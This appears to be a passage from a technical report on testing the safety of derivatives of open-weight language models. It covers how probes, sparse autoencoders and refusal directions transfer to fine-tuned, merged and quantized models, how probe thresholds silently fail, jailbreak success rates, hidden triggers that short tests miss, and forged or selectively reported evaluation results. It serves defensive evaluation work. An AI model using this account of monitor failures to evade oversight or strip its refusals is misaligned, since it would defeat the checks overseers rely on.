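A merged model needs its own test for every safety property claimed for it, even if both parents passed the same test. The most informative prompts are those that only one parent refuses, or that either parent narrowly refuses, because averaging is most likely to change those answers. The tests should also cover each parent's known faults and dangerous tasks that combine the parents' abilities, such as one that needs F1's medical knowledge and F2's programming skill. The results apply only to the factors used, because a merge with 70% of F1's changes is a different model from one with 50%.

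For the small family, Q is the most important file to test because it is the one people download, and testing it covers the combined effect of the merge and quantization. If Q fails, testing M would show whether the fault was there before quantization, and so whether the other quantized versions of M are likely to have it too.

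## Whether interpretability tools still work on derivatives

A refusal test shows only how a model answers the prompts in the test. Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, which may reveal a problem that none of the prompts trigger. Some of these tools are expensive to make, and nobody will build a new set for every derivative, so an assessor who has tools made for B will want to use them on F1 or Q. Reused tools often still work, but they can give wrong readings with no visible sign of failure.

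### Three kinds of tool

For each token of text, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation, written x here. Most layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which is where most interpretability tools measure activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that computes a score w·x + b, where w and b come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. A monitoring system flags any prompt whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

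A steering direction is a list of numbers d that someone adds to the activation x to change the model's behaviour: x ← x + αd, where α sets the strength. The usual way to find a refusal direction is to average the activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones.

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features that people can try to interpret. It computes

h = σ(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

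where h has many more entries than x, but training keeps almost all of them at zero for any given token. Each entry of h is one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which might all mention explosives, for example.

Published autoencoders exist for relatively few models. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team trained them on the base versions of six models, before any chat training, and on the instruct version of Qwen3.5-27B. Someone who wants to examine a fine-tune of the Qwen3-8B chat model therefore has to use autoencoders trained on the base model from which that chat model was made.

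Knowing a derivative's true parent helps predict whether interpretability tools will work on it. Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so its autoencoders should work better than the model labels suggest on the eight fine-tunes that Ritch matched to that version.

### Why a shared base helps

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, so the derivative is likely to represent most things in the same way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's existing computations and adds to them. A probe made for one model would give meaningless scores on a separately trained model, because the two have no common layout for their internal representations.

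Further training can still move a concept to a different direction or layer, shift all the activations, or create features missing from the parent's autoencoder. A tool can fail even on a model that behaves exactly like its parent. If someone copies B and rotates the copy's residual stream by a matrix R without changing the outputs, each activation x becomes Rx, and B's probe computes w·Rx instead of w·x. B's refusal results would still apply to the copy, but B's probes would not work on it until someone replaced w with Rw.

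### Two measures of fit

Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce:

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0.

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_tool) / (L_removed − L_model).

L_model is the model's normal prediction error, L_tool is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_removed is its error when zeros replace the activation.

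Suppose the three losses for the parent are L_removed = 10, L_tool = 3.2 and L_model = 3.0. The autoencoder recovers 6.8/7, or 97%. If L_tool is 3.9 on a derivative and the other two losses are unchanged, the autoencoder recovers 6.1/7, or 87%.

The error that the autoencoder adds grows from 0.2 on the parent to 0.9 on the derivative, although the percentage falls only from 97% to 87%. The reconstruction multiplies the parent's perplexity by about 1.2 and the derivative's by about 2.5. The percentage stays high because deleting an entire layer's activations is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. It is therefore better to report the three losses as well.

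### Autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of reuse in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions, then swapped the autoencoders within each pair. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own. Reuse also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart.

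These good results exclude unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The reused autoencoders could not reconstruct these activations, and the errors spread to later tokens. Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base autoencoder on the chat model's activations for 5 million more tokens, less than 1% of the 800 million they had used to train an autoencoder from scratch.

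Later work mostly agrees. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which generates text by a different process, diffusion. The base model's autoencoders worked about as well on the instruct version as the instruct version's own, except at the deepest layer tested. Tsatsos cites a 2026 comparison by Galichin and colleagues across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. Most features remained relevant in the chat models but were active in different patterns, which matters to anyone relying on the features' labels.

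The result was even better for a medical derivative. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an autoencoder from Google's Gemma Scope 2 left only 0.28% of the variance unexplained when MedGemma-4B processed medical text. The paper says the autoencoder was trained on Gemma 2, but this is probably a slip, since *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study a Gemma 3 model. The discrepancy shows how easily people can lose track of which model a tool was made for.

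### Autoencoders on compressed models

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether a model's sparse autoencoders can be reused after the model is pruned. They used Wanda, which removes weights that are small or that multiply weak inputs, to remove half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the original autoencoders, run on the pruned models, with new ones trained on the pruned models' activations.

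In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance and the retrained one explained 88.3%. The original scored higher on loss recovered, at 98.8% against 98.2%. The gap in explained variance was wider at the output of the attention step, where the original explained 80.2% and the retrained one 85.9%.

Gupte and colleagues also pruned the original autoencoder and recommend this as a low-compute substitute for retraining. With a quarter of its weights removed, it explained 86.7% of the variance and recovered 99.0% of the loss. But the unmodified autoencoder performed almost identically, so there seems to be little reason to alter it.

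An autoencoder can also fit a badly damaged model well. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied a published autoencoder to Gemma 3 1B before and after pruning half the model's weights with Wanda. Unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they concluded that the autoencoder remained usable. But the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text.

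Unexplained variance can't reveal this because it measures only how closely the autoencoder reproduces the activations, whatever they are. A few very large components can also dominate the measure. If one component has a variance of 1,000 and a safety-related feature has a variance of 1, an autoencoder that captures the first but completely misses the second leaves only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained. MedGemma's 0.28% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

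The loss-recovered metric wouldn't have helped either. A perplexity of 34,020 corresponds to a loss of about 10.4, which may be no better than the loss with the activations removed, so the formula could divide by a number close to zero. An assessor should first check that the derivative itself works.

Neither study tested quantization, the most common kind of compression on the hub. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) cites an earlier paper by Duan, which found that quantization can damage autoencoder features while perplexity stays stable. A good perplexity score for Q would therefore not be enough reason to trust B's autoencoder on Q.

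### Probes and their thresholds

Duan gives the broadest evidence on probes. Duan trained them on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then altered the models in twelve ways without changing the probes, and compared the probes' accuracy in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

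The measure was again AUROC, this time for ranking positive examples above negative ones. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization caused a large drop in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning with adapters caused one in 43% to 54%. About one case in seven ended below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe, after fine-tuning, but none did after quantization alone.

The result also depended on what the probe detected. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes for personal information, but in only 8% for probes for requests the model should refuse. Some of the adapters had trained the models to remove personal information, which probably changed what the first kind of probe relied on.

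Tsatsos got more encouraging results from larger changes. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them to each model's instruct version and to a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so it can tolerate a large rotation if the two groups of prompts stay on opposite sides of its boundary.

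The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's main test used XSTest, which also supplied the prompts for the refusal probe that held up best in Duan's experiments. The rest of the difference may come from which tokens each study probed. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used only the final token of a chat-formatted prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base-model probes transferred well at the tokens of the text itself but less well at the point where the model forms its answer.

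However, XSTest probes are not always safe to reuse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusals lowered the accuracy of standard probes on XSTest by 8.1 points.

A probe's old threshold can become useless after a model update even if its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a public successor. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose to 15.12% in the worst case. It at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test.

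AUROC doesn't detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. For scores that follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-alarm rate to about 15%.

Both problems can be repaired with little effort. In Duan's experiments, retraining a probe on the changed model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so the model still encoded the information, but differently. Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations x′ back to the old ones. The old probe then scores Ax′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it by a lenient criterion, which required recovering only half of the lost accuracy or bringing AUROC above 0.70.

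The repair requires a copy of the parent, which is another reason to know exactly which file the parent was. The repair also leaves the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the mapping, and with one of them the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of their first round.

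### The disagreement over safety directions

Several researchers have found that refusal directions move during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted during instruction tuning in all three language models it tracked, most sharply early in training and most consistently in the deeper layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the refusal direction in base models had very low cosine similarity with the one in their post-trained versions, and only a limited effect on those versions.

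Han and Takahashi, whose audit of public fine-tunes appears in an earlier section, nevertheless built a safety patch on the assumption that one direction can serve a whole family. They extracted a direction v from the instruct model by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Then they changed certain weight matrices in each derivative:

W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW).

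Because v has length one, vᵀW′ = (1 + λ)vᵀW. With λ = 0.2, the patch makes the part of the layer's output along v 20% larger and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In the main version, each layer has its own v. Extracting the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

The table shows the average change in points after patching the derivatives, on the same scores as in the audit. Positive numbers are improvements.

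| Family | Derivatives | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Acceptance | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Safety improved on average in every family, but the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On the 27-billion-weight models, the losses slightly exceeded the gains across the four scores. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives also got worse overall. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because using only one of the three AI judges could turn a safety gain into a loss.

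Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of parent. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* extracted its direction from base models that had not yet had safety training. Han and Takahashi extracted theirs from a model that already refused, and applied it mostly to that model's descendants. In the small family, a direction from B might therefore work on F1 if B is an instruct model, and have much less effect if it isn't.

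Drift is also a poor predictor of whether a direction still works. Among the Llama derivatives, the cosine between the parent's refusal direction and the derivative's own ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Aegis-SFT-DPO had a low cosine, yet the patch raised its average score by 6.5 points. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative with a cosine close to 1, gained only 0.1 points.

When the original model's refusal direction is reused in a fine-tune, the layer where it is applied may matter more than its angle to the fine-tune's own refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested this reuse on a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat. The original direction worked best in the layer where the fine-tune's refusal was strongest, rather than the layer it came from. Applied there, it cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack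 from 31% to 4%.

Refusal may also depend on several directions, which could stay in place as a group while the average direction moves among them. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report finding such a group and using it to repair models they had fine-tuned themselves. One Llama model refused only 4% of a set of harmful prompts after being fine-tuned to classify news articles. The repair raised this to 100% and lowered accuracy on the news task by one point.

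The side effects of a direction depend partly on the prompts used to find it. Han and Takahashi replaced their harmless prompts, many of which sounded harmful, with ordinary instructions. The average change for Vikhr-Instruct, one of the models the patch had made worse, went from −1.8 points to +0.5. A label such as "refusal, Llama-3.2-1B" is therefore incomplete without the prompts. Since the patch changes the weights, a patched model is a new derivative and needs its own safety test.

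### Comparing parent and child directly

An autoencoder trained on the parent model may lack features for what fine-tuning added. Training another autoencoder on the child and matching the two sets of features is unreliable. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds, fewer than 4% of the features matched closely. A mismatch between parent and child features could therefore come from randomness in training the autoencoders rather than from fine-tuning.

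A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both models at once. It takes the activations x_B and x_F that the parent and child produce for the same token, and computes a single list of features h. It then reconstructs both:

x̂_B = D_B h and x̂_F = D_F h, leaving out constant terms.

Each feature has one vector in D_B, for the base model, and another in D_F, for the fine-tuned model. Vectors that point in similar directions suggest that fine-tuning did not change the feature's concept. If the D_B vector is close to zero, fine-tuning may have created the concept, and an assessor should check that feature first for unexpected behaviour.

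Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual method of training crosscoders can make a concept look new in the fine-tuned model when the parent has it too. The method penalizes the size of each feature's direction in both models, so training may shrink a weak but real direction in the parent to zero. A different rule for keeping most features inactive largely fixed this.

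A crosscoder also depends on having the right parent. If F1's uploader named the base version of a model when F1 came from the instruct version, the laboratory's safety training would appear to be a change made by F1's developer. Each pair of models also requires training a new crosscoder, so the method makes sense mainly for widely used derivatives.

If pruning has changed the width of the layers, the parent's tools no longer fit. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved autoencoders between models of different sizes by fitting a linear map plus a constant between the models' residual streams. This approach might also work for pruned derivatives, although they did not design it for that.

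### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

The most serious objection to reusing an autoencoder is that good reconstruction doesn't show that its labels are still correct. Suppose a feature in B is active when the text is about poisons, and B's developer labels it "poison". After medical fine-tuning, the same direction in F1 might be active for any mention of a drug dose. The autoencoder would reconstruct F1's activations just as well, but someone using the old label would mistake text about drug doses for text about poisons.

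*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an autoencoder with a better fit can be less useful. Autoencoders trained on a fine-tuned model had much lower reconstruction error than those trained on its base, but they were far worse at detecting AI-generated text.

Checking which texts activate the feature in F1 would reveal a change like the one in the poison example. It wouldn't show whether F1 still uses the feature in the same way, which takes an experiment. If h is the feature's activation and d its direction, the tester replaces x with x − hd, which removes that feature's contribution and leaves everything else alone. The effect on a behaviour m, such as the model's preference for refusing, is

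Δ = m(x) − m(x − hd).

The tester measures Δ in B and F1 on the same set of prompts, chosen in advance, then repeats the test with other features of similar strength as controls. If removing the feature weakens refusals of poison requests by a similar amount in both models, and removing the controls has little effect in either, the feature has probably kept its role.

Subtracting only hd is important because it avoids adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Borobia and colleagues also removed single features, but they put the autoencoder's full reconstruction back into the model each time. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, removing features changed the output by 0.695 on their scale if the features had a close match after pruning, and by 0.696 if they didn't. They concluded that you can't tell how important a feature is from whether it survives pruning. But if they compared each output with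 that of the untouched model, most of the change may have come from reconstruction error, which would be almost the same whichever feature they removed.

Gupte and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the features for one fact, such as the country a city is in, and checking whether the pruned Gemma model changed that fact and no others. In the residual stream, the original autoencoder did better than the retrained one on three facts about Nobel prize winners and worse on three facts about cities. This is good evidence that many of the original autoencoder's features kept their roles after pruning, at least for simple facts.

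Safety-related features need the same test on the derivative where they will be used. If B's refusal feature passed on F1, that would justify using that feature on F1, but not the tens of thousands of other features in the same autoencoder.

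## Attaching evaluation results to lineage records

If a tester finds that F1 still refuses dangerous requests, or that B's probe still works on F1, other people can rely on that result only if they know which file the tester ran and how. Most published results leave this out, so an assessor who wants to compare a derivative with its parent usually has to test the parent again too.

### What a record has to contain

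The same model can get very different scores on the same test. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the software that ran the test. The paper also reports reruns of 14 published tests on three models. In one test, the same recipe selected different examples the second time. In another, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced real answers. Neither problem could have been found from the overall scores.

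The table lists what a record of B's refusal rate would need, with invented entries. It also shows whether each item has a place in the result file described in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* and in Every Eval Ever, the shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed.

| Field | Entry for B | Hugging Face | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Refuses at least 90% of plain harmful requests in English | No | No |
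| Model | Tensor digest, and a digest that also covers the template, tokenizer and default settings | Repository only | Name only |
| Test | Version, and digest of the 1,000 prompts | Benchmark and task; version optional | Dataset; prompts optional |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, at most 512 tokens | Free text | Optional |
| Chat template | B's own, with no system prompt | Free text | Optional |
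| Scorer | Digest of the judge model, and its instructions | Only through the benchmark's configuration | Optional |
| Result | 980 refusals, with every answer in a separate file | Score, with an optional link to logs | Score, with an optional file of answers |
| Evaluator and date | Name, date and relationship to B's developer | Optional | Evaluator required; test date optional |
| Holds for | Exact copies; 8-bit versions that pass a short check | No | No |
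| Signature | Evaluator's signature on everything above | Optional token for tests run on Hugging Face's own service | No |

Testers choose different temperatures, so the record has to give the one they used. Three safety benchmarks that Fraser and colleagues cite used 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. The judge needs its own digest because it is often a derivative too. Fraser and colleagues' judge was a 4-bit version of a Mistral model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled answers.

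The "holds for" field connects the result to the lineage graph. The evaluator uses it to list the kinds of change that the result should survive, the evidence for this, and any check that someone has to run first. The result doesn't extend to changes not on the list. The list would be short for a refusal rate, but for a tampering evaluation with a million-dollar budget, it could include all fine-tuning since B, as long as the total cost is below that budget.

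### How complete existing records are

Hugging Face's result files are the easiest to find, because the scores appear on the model's own page. Anyone can propose a result file, and only the benchmark, the task and the score are required. The file has no field for the model's version, so if B's owner replaces the weights, the old score can stay on the page. The repository's history can show which weights were there when the score was added, but not which ones the evaluator ran. A lineage tool could automatically gather the results for a whole family through the interface documented in Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, which gives programs all the scores for a model.

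Every Eval Ever covers far more of what a record needs, but few of its fields are required. This lets it accept old results from papers and leaderboards, which rarely give full settings. Its database holds about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the format. That number of models is less than 1% of the number on Hugging Face, and the most frequently tested ones are closed GPT models. None of the 25 most common benchmarks is a dedicated safety test. The group's tool for copying results to Hugging Face handles only four benchmarks, all measuring knowledge or reasoning.

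Model names in the database are inconsistent and can leave out important details. Its list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". One converter records a Qwen model run through Ollama as "ollama/qwen2.5-0.5b", which doesn't show how the model was quantized. Contributors could put a digest in the format's field for additional details, but they would first have to agree on how to compute it.

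*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 public results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers reported none of the basic settings in these cases, and the outsiders reported 16.6% of them.

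Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error.

A complete record can still be wrong. OWASP CycloneDX's guide includes an example entry that gives Qwen-7B an MMLU score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval doesn't contain the score, apparently because someone centered it on the 95% confidence level instead of the result. A program could easily catch this error, but not a plausible score attached to the wrong file.

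### Results that hardware or mathematics can vouch for

An attested evaluation ties a score to a file more firmly than an evaluator's signature can. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses secure hardware. The developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files into a protected area. Software there computes digests of the model, the test program and the prompts, runs the test, and obtains a signed statement linking those digests to the score. A public log stores the statement. This design can keep the prompts secret from the developer and the weights secret from the evaluator.

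The same system can quantize a model and sign a statement that identifies both versions by digest and says one was made from the other. For Q, this would prove that M was the source. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the quantized model and deploy the original, treating the result as a valid approximation. But someone still has to compare how the two models behave.

Their prototype could not use a graphics processor, so it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for a 4-bit Llama model, compared with $0.12 for an unprotected 16-bit version on a graphics processor. The protected NVIDIA graphics processors described earlier have removed most of this cost because they run most language-model queries almost as fast as unprotected ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that also covers several connected processors,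 which Schnabl and colleagues had listed as a missing feature.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them to certify test scores for models with secret weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for large language models. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, 300 prompts would take about 11 hours.

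The method by Liang and colleagues has two limitations as evidence about refusals. It scores the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts, so it doesn't directly count refusals in answers the model writes freely. It also rounds the weights to integers before the proof, so strictly speaking, the certificate applies to a quantized derivative of the model.

These systems are research prototypes. They are less necessary for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can download open weights and repeat the test. They would be most useful when the test is expensive or the prompts have to stay secret.

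### Four states for each claim

A lineage tool could use such records to give each file one of four states for a particular claim:

- **Tested:** someone ran the full test on this exact file, and the claim held.
- **Carried over after a short check:** the claim held for a relative, the "holds for" list includes the link between the two, and the file passed the required check.
- **Not covered:** no result applies.
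- **Contradicted:** a valid result for this file shows that the claim is false.

A direct result always takes priority over an inherited one. The table applies the four states to the small family, using invented results. "Carried over" is short for the second state.

| Model | How it was made | Refuses at least 90% of plain harmful requests | Scores below the danger threshold in biology | Has no hidden trigger |
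|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Trained by the laboratory | Tested | Tested | Not covered |
| F1 | Fine-tuned from B on medical questions | Contradicted | Carried over | Not covered |
| F2 | Fine-tuned from B on code | Not covered | Carried over | Not covered |
| M | Merged from F1 and F2 | Tested | Not covered | Not covered |
| Q | Quantized from M to 4 bits | Carried over | Not covered | Not covered |

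For refusals, F1 is contradicted because it refused only 82% of requests in a full test. F2 is not covered, because nobody has tested it and fine-tuning can weaken refusals unpredictably. F1's failure is a reason to test F2 soon, but it doesn't show that F2 would fail. M needed its own test because its parents' scores do not limit its score. It refused 96% of requests.

Q inherits M's result because M's evaluator allowed for 4-bit quantization, a rebuild reproduced Q exactly, and Q passed a paired retest on 300 prompts. The retest showed that Q's refusal rate was unlikely to be more than 3.5 points below M's, and M's rate was high enough to stay above 90% after such a drop. If M's refusal rate had been only 91%, Q would have needed a full test.

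The biology claim has a different pattern because B's developer ran a tampering evaluation with a million-dollar budget. F1 and F2 each cost a few hundred dollars to train. The short check is to confirm from the weights that they descend from B, and from the training records that they stayed within the budget. The claim doesn't cover M or Q because the testers did not try merging. This is strict, since two cheap fine-tunes are unlikely to produce a dangerous merge, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

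Even B is "not covered" for hidden triggers, because no practical test tries every possible input. B's developer could record a narrower claim, for example that a particular search method found no trigger.

### How much a short retest can show

Q's paired retest compared its verdicts with M's on 300 prompts. If x of n verdicts changed, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true change rate is the value of p that satisfies

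Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of seeing x or fewer changes if the true rate is p. With no changes, the equation reduces to (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives a limit of about 1%. With five changes, the limit is about 3.5%. The refusal rate cannot fall by more than the share of verdicts that change, so these are also upper limits on that fall.

The limit can overstate the possible net loss when many verdicts change in both directions, as they did in some of Kaya's 8-bit models. If 30 of 300 verdicts change, the upper limit on the change rate is about 13%. But if 15 of those are new refusals and 15 are lost ones, the 95% upper limit on the net loss is only about 3 percentage points. The record should therefore give both counts and list the lost refusals, since one of them may involve a much more dangerous request than the rest.

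Differences can accumulate along a chain of derivatives. If three successive derivatives each pass a check that lets them differ from their immediate parent on up to 3.5% of prompts, the third could differ from the original model on about 10%. Each check should therefore compare the derivative with its nearest fully tested ancestor.

These limits hold only if the 300 prompts are representative of the requests the claim covers. They don't rule out a hidden trigger. If a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, the chance that any of the 300 prompts contains it is about 0.03%. Someone who knows the phrase can use it whenever they like, so its rarity in ordinary prompts doesn't limit the harm.

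### Recording whether an interpretability tool fits

How well a tool works on a derivative model needs a separate record, because the model can keep its parent's refusal rate even when the parent's tools stop working on it. Here is an invented record for a probe that detects harmful prompts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Digest of the probe; layer 12, last token of the prompt |
| Made for | Digest of B |
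| Used on | Digest of F1, with its chat template |
| Test prompts | Digest of 1,000 labelled prompts and 3,000 other harmless ones |
| AUROC | 0.96 on B, 0.95 on F1 |
| False alarms with B's threshold | 1.0% on B, 6.2% on F1 |
| False alarms with a new threshold | 1.0% on F1, measured on separate prompts |

With the old threshold, results for F1 contradict the claim that the probe flags about 1% of harmless prompts. The claim is also tested with the new threshold. This test needs more than 300 harmless prompts, because a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only about three false alarms in 300, too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

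For a sparse autoencoder, the record would give the unexplained variance and the three losses behind the "loss recovered" score. It would also list each feature that someone has tested by removing it, give the effect in both models, and mark all other features "not covered".

### The cost of retesting a hub

Testing every text model on Hugging Face would be affordable for a large company, but testing only the popular ones would cost far less and cover nearly all downloads. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

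- The hub has 441,895 text-generation models, and 1.5% of them receive 99.2% of downloads, as on the hub as a whole.
- Each prompt and answer together use 500 tokens, at the price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens that Schnabl and colleagues give for a model with 8 billion weights.
- Judging the answers costs as much as generating them, and loading each model takes ten minutes at $0.89 an hour.
- The parent's answers are already on file.
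- A biology attack takes 17 hours on two processors, as in *Deep Ignorance*, at $2.50 per processor-hour.

| Test | Per model | All text models | Most-downloaded 1.5% (about 6,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retest with 300 prompts | $0.51 | $225,000 | $3,400 |
| Full refusal test with 1,000 prompts, run five times | $6.15 | $2.7 million | $41,000 |
| Biology attack, not counting the tests afterwards | $85 | $38 million | $560,000 |

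Larger models would cost more to test, while processing many prompts at once would reduce the price. A short retest of each newly uploaded text model would cost only about $165 a day in total, if text models make up the same share of the hub's 2,400 daily additions as of its existing models.

Staff time could cost much more than computing. If a tenth of the models failed the short retest and a specialist paid $100 an hour spent an hour on each failure, the reviews would cost $4.4 million for all text models and about $66,000 for the popular ones.

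Prioritizing models for testing by popularity makes most sense for accidental loss of refusals, which mainly affects ordinary users. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because one person can do harm with a model that nobody else downloads. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Another refusal test of those models would add little.

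### Forged and selective results

A dishonest uploader could invent a good score. The simplest defence for an open-weight model is to repeat the test, which a hub could do for a random sample of submitted results. Hugging Face already marks a score as verified if the test ran on its own computing service.

Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every published result may be genuine. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, warns that a developer can run many attested tests and disclose only the favourable ones. A model with a 20% chance of passing a test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Imamura therefore recommends that the people who rely on results specify the tests they require. They could also ask for a public log entry at the start of each test, so that missing results would be visible. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for a test plan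 registered in advance, but they found it filled in 0.0% of the time.

Model owners on Hugging Face can also hide results on their own pages and close other people's proposals to add a score. Every Eval Ever stores results outside the model's repository and keeps conflicting scores side by side, which makes it a better place to record a "contradicted" result.

### Leaked and hazardous tests

Hugging Face's benchmarks are datasets on the hub, so the prompts can easily end up in a derivative's training data, by accident or on purpose. Liang and colleagues avoid this by making the developer commit to the weights before the evaluator chooses the prompts. Recording the digest of an open-weight model's file before choosing the prompts has the same effect. The evaluator can then download the file and test it with new prompts that the uploader never sees.

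The evaluator can publish a digest of the secret prompts combined with a long random number, so that nobody can use the digest to confirm a guess at the prompts. When the evaluator retires the test and releases the prompts and the number, anyone can check that they match the digest.

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as the exact questions on which a model gave useful help with a biological weapon. A public record could still include the model's digest, the evaluator, the date and whether the score stayed below a threshold fixed in advance. Only approved people would have access to the details.

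Even that can reveal too much, since a public list of models marked "contradicted" for biology would help someone looking for a dangerous one. The evaluator would have to withhold the outcome for every model tested, because if it withheld only the bad results, readers would soon learn what a missing result meant. The public would then know only that a test had taken place, which is too little to justify any of the four states.

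### Labels that reassure too much

People may read a simple label such as "verified" as a general guarantee, but the word already has two meanings in this field. On Hugging Face, it means that a test ran on the company's own service. On the EvalEval Coalition's site, it means that an organisation submitted the data through its own account (*Get a verified checkmark*). A developer could therefore get the second kind of checkmark for a score that nobody else has reproduced.

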